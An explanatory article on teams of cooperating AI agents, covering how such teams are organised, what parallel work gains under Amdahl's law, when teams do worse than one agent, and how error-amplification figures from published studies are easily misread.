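# Teams of cooperating AI agents: what parallel work gains, how it goes wrong, and why agreement is weak evidence

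## What is a team of AI agents, and how can one be organised?

A team of AI agents is a group of programs, each built around a large language model, that work together on one task. Each agent can plan, use tools such as a web browser or a command line, and choose its next step based on the results. People use these teams to write software, search large collections of documents and, more recently, do mathematics. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours using a model from the AI company Anthropic. Ordinary teams are much smaller. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, Anthropic's manual for teams in its coding tool, recommends starting with three to five agents for most work. Many organisations that run agents do not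 yet use teams. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and startups, and found that as of mid-2026 few of them connected agents on purpose, with coding as the main exception.

The idea of a team of AI agents is older than language models. In the "blackboard systems" of the 1970s, several specialist programs read and wrote partial solutions in a shared memory. The field of distributed artificial intelligence took shape around 1980 and studied how programs could divide a problem among themselves. The teams that researchers began to build from language models in 2023 mostly exchange ordinary prose, whereas the earlier programs exchanged data in fixed formats.

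### An agent and its context

An agent is a language model run in a loop. Reid and colleagues divide the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, and observes the outcome. The model only produces text. Software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions, such as running a command or opening a file, and turns the outcome back into text for the model to read. Further software, called the scaffold, supplies the tools and sometimes a memory. A model that answers a question once is not an agent. Neither is a program that calls a model at points a programmer fixed in advance, which Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents* calls a "workflow". Words like "plan" and "decide" describe the kind of output the system produces and are not claims about what goes on inside it.

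At each step the model works from its context, meaning the text in front of it at that moment: the instructions, the descriptions of its tools, and a record of what it has done and what came back. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, give this an exact form. An agent's history begins with the task description and nothing else. The model picks an action on the basis of that history, the environment returns an observation, and the software appends the two:

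new history = old history + (action, observation)

The next action depends on the new history, and so on. If the history outgrows the maximum length, the software has to cut something.

That maximum is now large. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 2,500 pages at its estimate of 500 pages per 200,000 tokens. A long job can still fill it. Even before the context is full, models tend to recall details less accurately as it grows. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, this happens in every model, though the effect is weaker in some. This is one of the main reasons to use a team, since each agent has its own fresh context.

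The agents have separate contexts, so one agent has no access to what another has read or concluded until a person or a piece of software passes it on.

Many teams consist of copies of a single model. Human analysts differ in their schooling and past mistakes, but copies of a model have the same training, so if they also have the same tools, they differ only in what they have been shown. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes thirty agents built on one model that started at the same moment on a joint project to write a computer game. Eighteen of them opened a working copy of the code under exactly the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Copies can still behave differently, because models usually choose their words with an element of chance. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that agents behaved differently from run to run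 even on identical prompts. Two copies with the same context are like two draws from one distribution. They can differ, but they are likely to give the same answers and make the same errors.

### Four arrangements

Suppose someone is thinking of buying a kitchen equipment maker and asks five agents to prepare a report on its finances. How should the buyer connect the agents?

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations. They describe a team of AI agents by its members, the environment they share, the links along which information can pass, and a policy for combining results. The policy covers who may overrule whom and when the work stops.

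In the simplest arrangement, the agents have no contact and never see each other's output. Each of the five independent workers receives its instructions and documents, writes its part, and hands it in. A final step collects the parts. In Kim and colleagues' version, this step joins the texts end to end without comparing them or taking a vote, so nobody decides anything about the report as a whole until the buyer reads it. In other designs, the collecting step includes a vote.

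An orchestrator with workers is more common in practice. The orchestrator is an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and receives the results, and a worker is an agent that carries out an assigned part. In the example, the orchestrator would take the buyer's request and give revenue to one worker, debts to a second, taxes to a third and cash flow to a fourth. Each worker sees its assignment and whatever it looks up. The orchestrator sees the whole request and all four results, but not most of the work behind them. According to Anthropic's guide to context engineering, a worker may go through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The orchestrator decides what goes into the report, whether to accept a worker's conclusion, and when to stop.

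Work moves between agents through handoffs, in which one agent passes work to another with instructions or a summary. The receiving agent has only its own context, so the handoff has to include everything it will need. Anthropic's engineers found that each worker in their research system needs an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and a clear boundary to its task. When the lead agent wrote only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one worker investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both looked into the supply chains of 2025. Some commercial systems avoid this problem by forwarding the original context in full. Reid and colleagues describe customer-service systems that do this, in which a first agent routes the query to a specialist and then takes no further part, so often only one agent is active at a time.

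A team of peers has no orchestrator. All five agents can write to each other, and typically each one answers, reads the others' answers and revises its own, over several rounds. Each agent sees what the others send, but still not what they have read. The group makes the decision, and the work ends when the agents agree, or when the rounds run out and some rule determines the answer.

A mixed design keeps the orchestrator and adds some direct links between workers. Anthropic's coding tool offers teams of this kind. The lead agent starts the others and gives each a written brief, but not its own conversation history. The agents can write to one another by name and pick up jobs from a shared list, while the lead assigns work and assembles the findings. In the finance report, the debt worker could ask the revenue worker directly whether a large customer has really paid. This avoids relaying the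 question through the orchestrator, but the orchestrator may never learn of the exchange.

The number of channels grows much faster among peers than in a team with a hub. If every pair of *n* peers needs a channel, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which is 45 for ten agents. If one of the ten is the hub and the rest communicate only with it, there are 9. A mixture falls in between, and independent workers have no channels among themselves. A team the size of the Fermat team would need 999 channels with a hub, or 499,500 if every pair had a channel. A hub can still involve a lot of traffic, since an orchestrator may go back to its workers many times, and everything has to pass through it. If the debt worker discovers that the bank can call in a loan once sales fall below a certain level, the revenue worker learns this only if the orchestrator recognises the connection and passes it on. Anthropic's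 *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) names this as the arrangement's chief weakness, and adds that critical details often go missing after several such handoffs. Anthropic still recommends starting with an orchestrator for most uses, because it handles the widest range of problems with the least overhead.

None of these diagrams fixes an agent's permissions, that is, what it is technically able and allowed to read, change, spend or send.

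### Messages and shared stores

Agents can pass information along these links in two ways. The first is to send a message. The sender chooses what to include and who gets it, and the software places the text in the recipient's context. The second is to use a shared store that several agents can read and write, such as a code repository, a database, a folder of documents or a forum. An agent can leave a note there without knowing who will use it, and agents that start work later can still find it, though any reader has to look and know what to look for.

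The Fermat team relied heavily on shared stores. Martin explains that each agent worked in an isolated virtual machine, on its own branch (a private working copy) of the code, and submitted finished proofs to a common main branch, where a grader checked them. The agents also used an ordinary database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. The designers chose a database partly because it can handle a thousand agents writing at once.

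Some classifications treat the store as a kind of team. Both *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) and *DiLLS* (2026) list a "shared message pool" alongside centralised, decentralised and layered teams. *DiLLS* gives the example of MetaGPT, an early language-model team whose agents draw what they need from a common set of messages. It seems cleaner to separate the question of whether a team has a store from the question of how its agents are organised, since the Fermat team had both a lead that acted as a hub and a database that acted as a store, and peers with no leader can also use a forum. Some devices fall in between, such as a "message bus", where agents publish notices by topic and a router delivers each notice to the agents that subscribe to that topic.

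A shared store can also connect agents that nobody meant to connect. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, and point out that two employees' assistants may be linked through a shared calendar, document or codebase. Each assistant may act on the other's changes even though neither has sent the other a message.

### Dividing a task and repeating it

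Five agents can each do a different task, which Anthropic calls "sectioning", or all do the same task, which it calls "voting". The two are easy to confuse because both look like five agents working in parallel.

When the buyer divides the finance report among the five agents, it may be ready sooner and go deeper, since no single context has to hold all the documents. But only one agent reads the loan agreements. If it misses a clause, the other agents' outputs won't reveal the mistake, because they don't deal with that question. When the buyer instead has all five agents work out the same figure, such as the company's net debt, the work takes about as long as it would take one agent and costs about five times as much. The buyer then has five answers to compare, put to a vote or check against each other.

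Agreement can count as evidence only on points that more than one agent has worked on. When a team divides up the work, a report without internal conflicts doesn't show that the agents confirmed each other's findings, because each finding may have come from only one agent.

Whether agents divide work or repeat it is a separate choice from how they are arranged, although some pairings are usual. Orchestrators mostly divide work, peers who debate mostly repeat it because they all answer the same question, and independent workers do either. You can't always tell from the instructions whether agents divided the work or repeated it. In another experiment in *Patterns and problems*, 45 agents received an identical prompt to search the same 15 open-source projects for security flaws, but they used a forum to specialise in particular types of search and so divided much of the work. The remaining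 repetition came from a rule that the agents review each other's findings.

Both forms of work can go wrong, as the finance report shows. Error amplification is the increase in errors from combining agents, compared with one agent working alone with the same tools and budget. For example, the revenue worker reads thousands as millions, the cash-flow and debt workers build on its figure, and the finished report contains more wrong numbers than a lone agent's would have. Drift is gradual change in a goal, a constraint or a fact. The buyer asks for profit excluding last year's one-off land sale, the orchestrator passes this on as "underlying profit", and the worker writes "profit" in its summary, with the land sale included. A contradiction occurs when two outputs or actions are incompatible, such as when the debt chapter has a loan paid off in March but the cash-flow chapter deducts instalments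 on it for three more years. False consensus is agreement on a wrong answer. Asked separately whether the company can pay its debts, all five agents say yes because they relied on the same summary of the accounts, which omits a guarantee the company gave for another firm's loan.

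## What is gained by running many agents in parallel?

The buyer in the finance example might accept these risks to get the report by the afternoon. Suppose one agent would need ten hours to produce it. Nine of those hours are reading and calculation that can be split among agents, and one is planning and final assembly that can't. Ten agents finish the nine hours of work in 54 minutes. Planning and assembly still take an hour, so the report takes 1 hour and 54 minutes, and ten agents are about 5.3 times as fast as one.

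### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this argument about processors in 1967, and the general formula carries his name. Set the time that one agent needs at 1, and let *f* be the share of the work that can run in parallel. The rest, 1 − *f*, takes as long as it did before. With *n* agents the parallel share takes *f*/*n*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

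However many agents join, the speed-up stays below 1/(1 − *f*).

| Share that can run in parallel | 5 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the buyer added ninety more agents to the ten, the report would arrive 49 minutes earlier. If only half the work could run in parallel, the first ten agents would cut the time by slightly less than half.

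These figures are upper limits because they assume that the parallel work divides evenly, that no agent waits for a slower one and that messages take no time. The formula can also show how much of a task must be able to run in parallel to allow a given speed-up. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) quotes Anthropic's finding that parallel work cut the time for complex research queries by up to 90%. A 90% cut is a tenfold speed-up, which requires that more than 90% of the work can run in parallel. Few ordinary office tasks can be split up as fully as looking things up in many places.

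### A test on teams of one to five agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026) tested whether a law about processors holds for language models that write to each other in prose. The researchers used three programming jobs: writing a library of mathematical functions, analysing simulated data and drawing an image in code. Each job had twenty subtasks, with a test for each, and came in three versions: one with eighteen subtasks independent of each other, one with ten independent and ten in a chain, and one with sixteen that depended on one another. The researchers treated these as parallel shares of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. A team had one to five members, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The researchers ran each set-up five times because response times vary.

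In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance. Teams gained most on the highly parallel jobs, less on the mixed ones and almost nothing on the serial ones, which is the order Amdahl's law predicts. The median speed-up on the highly parallel jobs was 2.19. Even on these jobs, teams stayed significantly below the theoretical limit, though this was mainly true of the GPT and Gemini teams, and the Claude teams alone did not fall significantly short.

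In the second experiment the agents chose their own subtasks and sent each other messages about them. The median speed-up across all jobs dropped from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical self-organised team finished later than a single agent would have. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19, because agents overwrote each other's files or started on functions that relied on code not yet written. They also spent more rounds talking without completing anything. However, self-organised teams coped better with slow agents, because a faster agent could pick up the unfinished work. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average fell from 2.64 seconds to 1.42.

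Mieczkowski and colleagues call the first kind of team centralised and the second decentralised. But the centralised teams had no orchestrator. The researchers divided the work themselves, and they knew the dependencies because they had written them. The comparison is good evidence for fixed assignments when somebody already knows the dependencies. It doesn't show how well an orchestrator would have identified them, or what happens with fifty agents or with jobs that last for days.

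On the serial jobs, teams with assigned subtasks used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and finished 1.13 times as fast. Among the self-organised teams, token use rose with team size but speed did not. A team can also do worse work than one agent. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines when this happens, and sequential tasks are the main case.

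### Reading more than one context holds

Some jobs involve more material than one agent can hold in its context, however fast it works. Five workers with contexts of a million tokens each can read five million tokens between them, or roughly 12,500 pages. If each returns a summary of 2,000 tokens, the orchestrator reads only 10,000 tokens, a five-hundredth of the total, but it relies on each worker to notice what matters.

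Separate contexts can help even when everything would fit into one. Epoch AI points to a programming benchmark on which long stretches of nearly identical code confuse models. Separate contexts also reduce the memory each agent needs, because the computer stores intermediate results for every token in the context while a model works. If one agent does five unrelated jobs in a row, the results from the first four stay in memory throughout the fifth, whereas five separate agents would each need only the results from their own job.

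Anthropic's multi-agent research system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent running Claude Opus 4 on the company's internal test in 2025. According to Epoch AI, it also used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, and many of the improvements in such systems come from this extra use. A single agent might not be able to use that many tokens productively, which is an argument for using a team. But we can't tell from the 90.2% figure how a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens.

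### Repeated attempts

With a hard problem, as opposed to a long one, the user may prefer to have every agent try the whole thing. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. So

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

When a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and fifty give 99.5%. At a 1% success rate, ten attempts give a little under 10%, and a hundred give 63%.

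Attempts by copies of one model are rarely independent, so these figures are usually too optimistic. Suppose the model has a one-in-five chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a set, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, as before, but ten attempts at every problem will solve only about 45% of the set, and a thousand attempts won't get past 50%.

Something also has to identify the right answer. Suppose ten agents return ten answers, each with a 10% chance of being right, and the user picks one at random. The chance of picking a right answer is still 10%, the same as running one agent with a tenth of the compute. Voting doesn't help either, because the right answer is by assumption in the minority. Achieving the full gain given by the formula requires a check that accepts the right answer and rejects the others. An imperfect check limits the gain,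 even if it is fairly good. If a reviewer accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in twenty, the first answer accepted is right about 69% of the time, and further attempts don't raise that figure.

This is one reason agents have progressed so quickly in programming, where tests exist, and in formal mathematics, where a proof checker can pick out the successful attempt. The buyer has no comparable way to check whether a company will be able to pay its debts in three years.

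### Wider search and specialisation

Ten attempts are worth much less if all ten follow the same idea. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) use "idea basin" to mean a line of reasoning that a system settles into and does not leave. They ran OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a mathematics collection. Independent agents solved 8 problems (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and an organisation that worked in phases solved 18 (78%). Each improvement was a difference of only five problems. The phased system explores alternative approaches and has a team check each promising answer. Because it combined broader exploration with more checking, the scores do not show how much each contributed.

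Anthropic's search for software flaws, in which 45 agents used a forum to specialise, compares communicating and independent agents more directly. In the independent version, Anthropic assigned each agent a different section of the core code of the same 15 projects. The communicating agents could look wherever they liked, and a separate arbiter agent decided which of their findings were valid and new. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the communicating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

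That is about ten flaws per million tokens for the team against three for the independent agents. Much of the team's advantage came from its freedom to choose where to search. Roughly half of its finds lay outside the core code, where the independent agents had no instructions to look, and within the core code Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in flaws found per token. Independent agents with the same freedom might also have found more, though without a forum many of them would probably have searched the same places.

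Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The team used four times as many tokens but missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents had found, so it was probably still missing a good part of the flaws in the core code. It also found new flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout the run. Because the overlap is low, a user who wants to find as many flaws as possible has reason to use both methods.

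The agents in the team also built their own tools. Anthropic predicts that this kind of specialisation and coordination will come to dominate uncoordinated search, but the equal yields in the core code do not yet support that prediction. The choice of model mattered a great deal, since the same arrangement running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws. The task was also forgiving for a team, because an agent that misses a flaw does not harm any other agent's work.

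### Two very large proofs

The largest gains of 2026 were in mathematics, where agents do build on each other's work. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, including those a human author would skip. In August 2026, dozens of agents formalised this proof in 11 days in the programming language Lean. The result has 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines.

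In the first attempts, according to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The company then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory whose members helped build it, describes its central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could split a statement into smaller ones, look up which unproved pieces were ready for work, or search plain-language descriptions for a result to reuse. Statements and proofs were in separate files, so many agents could work at once without editing the same text.

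Formal mathematics suits this design because an agent can use a theorem as soon as someone has written down exactly what it states, before anyone has proved it. A long chain of dependent results can therefore be proved mostly in parallel, which in Amdahl's terms raises *f*. But if a statement is false, all the work that relies on it is wasted. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and that they caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's argument, and the second agent dropped its planned route. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a lemma a colleague had estimated at a few days' work relied on a theorem the project had estimated at months.

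The agents were poor at forecasting how long their parallel work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major component, a theorem of Barry Mazur's, would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

People wrote no mathematics during the run apart from the one-line statement of the goal. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, occasionally set priorities, such as asking the agents to finish the Mazur theorem soon. That is very little direction for a project of this size, but people had contributed a great deal beforehand. Peng and his collaborators at Columbia had designed the platform, and the proof depends on Lean's community library and adapts 106 files from two earlier human projects.

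The agents wrote about six billion tokens, which would take a single agent nearly two years writing 100 tokens a second nonstop. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* priced the output at $300,000, using the public rate of $50 per million tokens for a comparable model, and compared this with a £1 million, five-year grant for the human effort. The outlet offers the figure as an illustration. Anthropic ran its own model, and the calculation leaves out the text the agents read, the failed attempts and the salaries.

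The rerun with 1,000 agents gives a rough idea of what still more agents can add. It took about a ninth of the time and used a third of the output tokens, so the thousand agents together wrote about three times as much text per hour as the dozens of agents had in August. Writing faster and having less to write therefore contributed equally to the time saved. According to Martin, there was less to write partly because the new proof was one-seventh as long and the agents started with 47 lemmas (auxiliary theorems) that the first run had already proved. Tripling the pace is a small gain for so many extra agents. Some of them may have spent much of their time waiting for each other or for Lean, but the model and the tools had also changed, so the two runs are not a clean test of Amdahl's law.

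When the designers put all the agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own virtual machine fixed this. At the $40 per million output tokens listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the rerun's roughly two billion output tokens would cost about $80,000, again not counting the text the agents read.

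People took a larger part in the other big formalisation of the year. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 authors. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 contributors. The agents began with a blueprint of the argument, and the finished project's map has 100 milestones and draws on 715 papers and books. The team found a problem in a published argument for one of the component theorems and took a different route.

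Larger teams already exist. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) describes an 88-hour run, or about a hundred years of agent time if all 10,000 worked throughout. Mathematics suits teams this large because it divides into exact statements and a machine can check each one. The buyer's finance report has neither advantage, and a thousand agents would not produce it a thousand times better or faster.

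### Models trained to work in teams

Most of the teams described so far depend on human-written instructions. Anthropic's 2025 research system, for example, had fixed roles, such as searcher and citation agent, and its prompt specified how many workers to start for a given kind of question. In August 2025, Epoch AI argued that developers would instead train models to divide work, start other agents and settle conflicts, much as training had already replaced telling a model to think step by step. Training might also prevent some mistakes, such as starting fifty agents for a simple task.

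The 1,000-agent Fermat run partly fits that forecast. Its designers told the lead agent to divide the work but gave no other guidance on organisation. The agents managed without the special platform that had rescued the first project. It is hard to tell from the outside whether this was due to practice in teamwork or to a generally stronger model.

*Learning decentralized LLM collaboration with multi-agent actor critic* (Shuo Liu and colleagues, 2026, cited in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, 2026) applies actor-critic reinforcement learning to language models that work together without a central agent. In actor-critic methods generally, one part of the system chooses actions while another estimates how good the results will be. With several agents, the difficulty is assigning credit. When a team of five succeeds, the training procedure has to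 determine which agent's messages and actions helped.

Anthropic tested five models in teams that built computer games, and none of the teams made a good one. With 80 agents, teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but merged only a small fraction. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes merged, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes. It was the newest of the five but not the most capable, and Anthropic concludes that coordination does not emerge naturally from greater intelligence.

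## When does a team do worse than a single agent?

Kim and colleagues studied when adding agents makes the work worse by giving single agents and teams the same tasks, tools and computing budget. They tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The study appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

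Finance-Agent consists of tasks that typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes, such as analysing a company's earnings. BrowseComp-Plus requires combining information from several websites. Workbench consists of office tasks such as managing a calendar. In PlanCraft, the agent has to make an item in the game Minecraft from the materials it holds. SWE-bench Verified tests software repair, and Terminal-Bench tests work at the command line.

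The standard team had three workers or peers, plus an orchestrator if the arrangement called for one. An attempt used about 4,800 reasoning tokens on average (the tokens a model writes while working towards an answer), whether one agent or four worked on it. That is about 12 pages of text. With a fixed allowance, the tokens a team uses to coordinate can't be used for the task.

### Financial research and crafting

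The table shows a single agent's success rate on three of the benchmarks and how much higher or lower each kind of team scored.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent workers | Orchestrator | Peers | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.2% |
| Workbench | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.7% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.4% | −41.4% | −39.0% |

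The 80.8% gain on Finance-Agent is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% of questions answered. On PlanCraft every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and independent workers succeeded in only 17.0% of attempts. Results on BrowseComp-Plus were closer to those on Workbench. Single agents answered 31.8% of BrowseComp-Plus questions, peers did 9.2% better than that, an orchestrator made almost no difference, and independent workers did 35% worse. Averaged over these four benchmarks and all four kinds of team, the change was −3.5%, with a margin of error from −18.6% to +25.7%, so the average is of little use to someone with a particular job in mind.

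Kim and colleagues explain the two extremes with traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agents did. In the financial traces, several workers research a company in parallel. One can look at revenue trends while another looks at costs and a third compares the company with its market, because none needs another's answer before starting. This task closely resembles the buyer's report on the kitchen equipment maker.

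In the crafting trace, a single agent finishes the task in three turns. Three agents can hardly divide the same task. Each crafting action changes the inventory, and the next action depends on what the inventory then contains, so only one agent can usefully act at a time. One agent can look up a recipe quickly, but if the lookup is a separate assignment, agents have to write the instruction, report back and read the report, all of which uses tokens from the crafting budget.

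Teams take many more turns in general. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns per task, teams with an orchestrator 27.7 and mixed teams 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the averages:

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

where *n* is the number of agents. It gives about 157 turns for a team of ten, but the data behind it come from only a handful of arrangements with at most four agents, so that figure is a guess. The researchers did try larger teams with two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and got worse with nine. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, teams of peers peaked earlier, and teams with an orchestrator gained little beyond five.

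The crafting tasks were only slightly more complex than the financial ones: PlanCraft scores 0.419 on the researchers' 0-to-1 complexity scale, and Finance-Agent scores 0.407. The important difference is whether the parts of a task depend on each other. Amdahl's law assumes that coordination adds no overhead, so it doesn't account for the harm that extra agents can do here.

Coding agents can do worse in teams, even though people divide up software work all the time. Diyi Yang, a computer scientist at Stanford, reports in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the best coding agents "lose nearly half their capability when paired up to share work". Yang thinks the bottleneck is social intelligence rather than coding skill. If so, even a job that is easy to divide may go badly when the agents can't coordinate.

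### The 45% threshold

Single agents were already fairly good at PlanCraft and much weaker on Finance-Agent. Kim and colleagues found that single-agent performance was the most robust predictor of whether a team would help. If a single agent succeeds 90% of the time, a team can improve on it by at most ten percentage points, but it still has the overhead of coordinating.

They put a number on this by fitting an equation that predicts a system's success rate from, among other things, the number of agents, the single-agent baseline, and the product of the two. Leaving out the other terms, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

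*a* + *b* × (single-agent baseline)

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) gives *a* as 0.040 and *b* as −0.236. The sum *a* + *b* × baseline is zero when the baseline is 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Extra agents raise the predicted score when the baseline is below that rate and lower it when the baseline is above.

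Kim and colleagues tested the threshold on 16 pairings of a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, comparing the single agent with the best of the four teams each time. The threshold correctly predicted which would do better in 15 of them. GPT-5 nano, for example, fixed 5% of the software problems alone and 35% in its best team, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 70% alone and 55% in its best team. GPT-5 was the exception, fixing 65% alone and 70% as a team of peers.

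The 94% is less impressive than it looks. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so one task is worth five points, and the margin of error on each score is about 20 points either way. GPT-5's result went against the prediction by only one task, and several of the correct predictions were also right by only one task. Picking the best of four teams also favors the teams, because the highest of four noisy scores is often high by luck.

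Chance errors in the single agent's score would also create some tendency for weak baselines to go with large gains, even if the two were unrelated. Suppose an agent has bad luck and scores 30% when its true rate is 45%. The low score places it below the threshold and also makes the team's result look like an improvement. Yang and Shi avoid this in their own test by measuring each model's ability on different tasks from the ones they use to measure the gain.

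The published abstract calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", and the statistics support this caution. The 260 configurations come from six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar, so they provide less independent information than 260 unrelated results would. When Kim and colleagues correct for this, the p-value of the product term, on which the threshold depends, rises from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The single-agent baseline term remains significant on its own after the correction. But as Yang and Shi point out, the equation predicts how well a system performs, not how much it gains over one agent. A strong baseline term may only mean that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

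The effect of the threshold is also hard to separate from the nature of the tasks. Finance-Agent had a low baseline and tasks that divide well, while PlanCraft had a higher baseline and tasks that don't, so either the baseline or the type of task could explain the two largest effects. Results on the other benchmarks don't follow the threshold closely. Peers gained a little on Workbench despite a baseline of 62.9%, and independent workers lost heavily on BrowseComp-Plus despite a baseline of 31.8%. At most, a low baseline suggests that some kind of team is worth trying.

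Kim and colleagues later ran three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Model | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% |

The model with the strongest baseline gained least, as the rule predicts. The equation did less well at choosing the type of team. It predicted that the mixed design would be best for all three models, but that design wasn't best for any of them.

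### Two measures of error amplification

The most often repeated numbers from this study are that independent workers amplify errors 17.2 times and that an orchestrator holds this down to 4.4 times. The first number can't mean that a team of independent workers gives 17 times as many wrong answers as one agent. Single agents in the study failed 53.4% of the time, so a team that failed every task would have only 1.87 times as many failures.

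The study contains two measures with similar names. The task-level measure is the one that matches the ordinary meaning of error amplification:

task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

By this measure, failures rise to only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single-agent rate. The average success rates give similar ratios. Independent workers succeeded in 37.0% of attempts and single agents in 46.6%, so the independent workers failed 1.18 times as often (63.0/53.4). Teams with an orchestrator failed 1.01 times as often as single agents, which is practically no difference.

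The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, which Kim and colleagues derived from the tokens in the agents' traces. Each arrangement has one value, with 7.8 for peers and 5.1 for mixed teams. The researchers applied these values to all six benchmarks, so 4.4 is not a measurement of what happens in financial research specifically.

The researchers caused part of this confusion. The first version of the preprint defined error amplification as a ratio of failure probabilities, then used the same name for the 17.2 figure. In a January 2026 post on Google's research blog, Kim and colleagues described the figure as the rate at which one agent's mistake carries through to the final result. The revised preprint gives the two measures separate names, but it still includes the claim that independent teams "propagate errors to 17.2× baseline".

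In the abstract of the published article, Kim and colleagues give neither 17.2 nor 4.4. They report that the harm from error amplification depends on how well a single agent does, an effect they call "baseline-scaled error amplification", which remains statistically significant after correcting for the small number of benchmarks (p = 0.030). In the first preprint, amplification did significantly more damage on tasks with many tools (p = 0.007), but in the revised analysis, which adds two benchmarks, that effect is no longer distinguishable from chance (p = 0.332).

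Kim and colleagues also counted factual errors directly. Teams whose members check each other's work, through an orchestrator or among peers, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, and 31.4% fewer on Finance-Agent. Independent workers made 4.6% more. So an orchestrated team can have a trace-level amplification of 4.4 and still make fewer factual errors than one agent, because the two figures measure different things. Neither figure shows how a particular mistake passes from one agent to the next.

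### How far the results carry

The equation's cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out when fitting it. The figure was 0.513 in the first version, which used four benchmarks, so adding software repair and command-line work made the equation noticeably worse. It is better at ranking arrangements, and picks the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. But those configurations came from the same benchmarks as the ones used for fitting, so the 87% is weaker evidence of how well the equation would work on a new kind of task.

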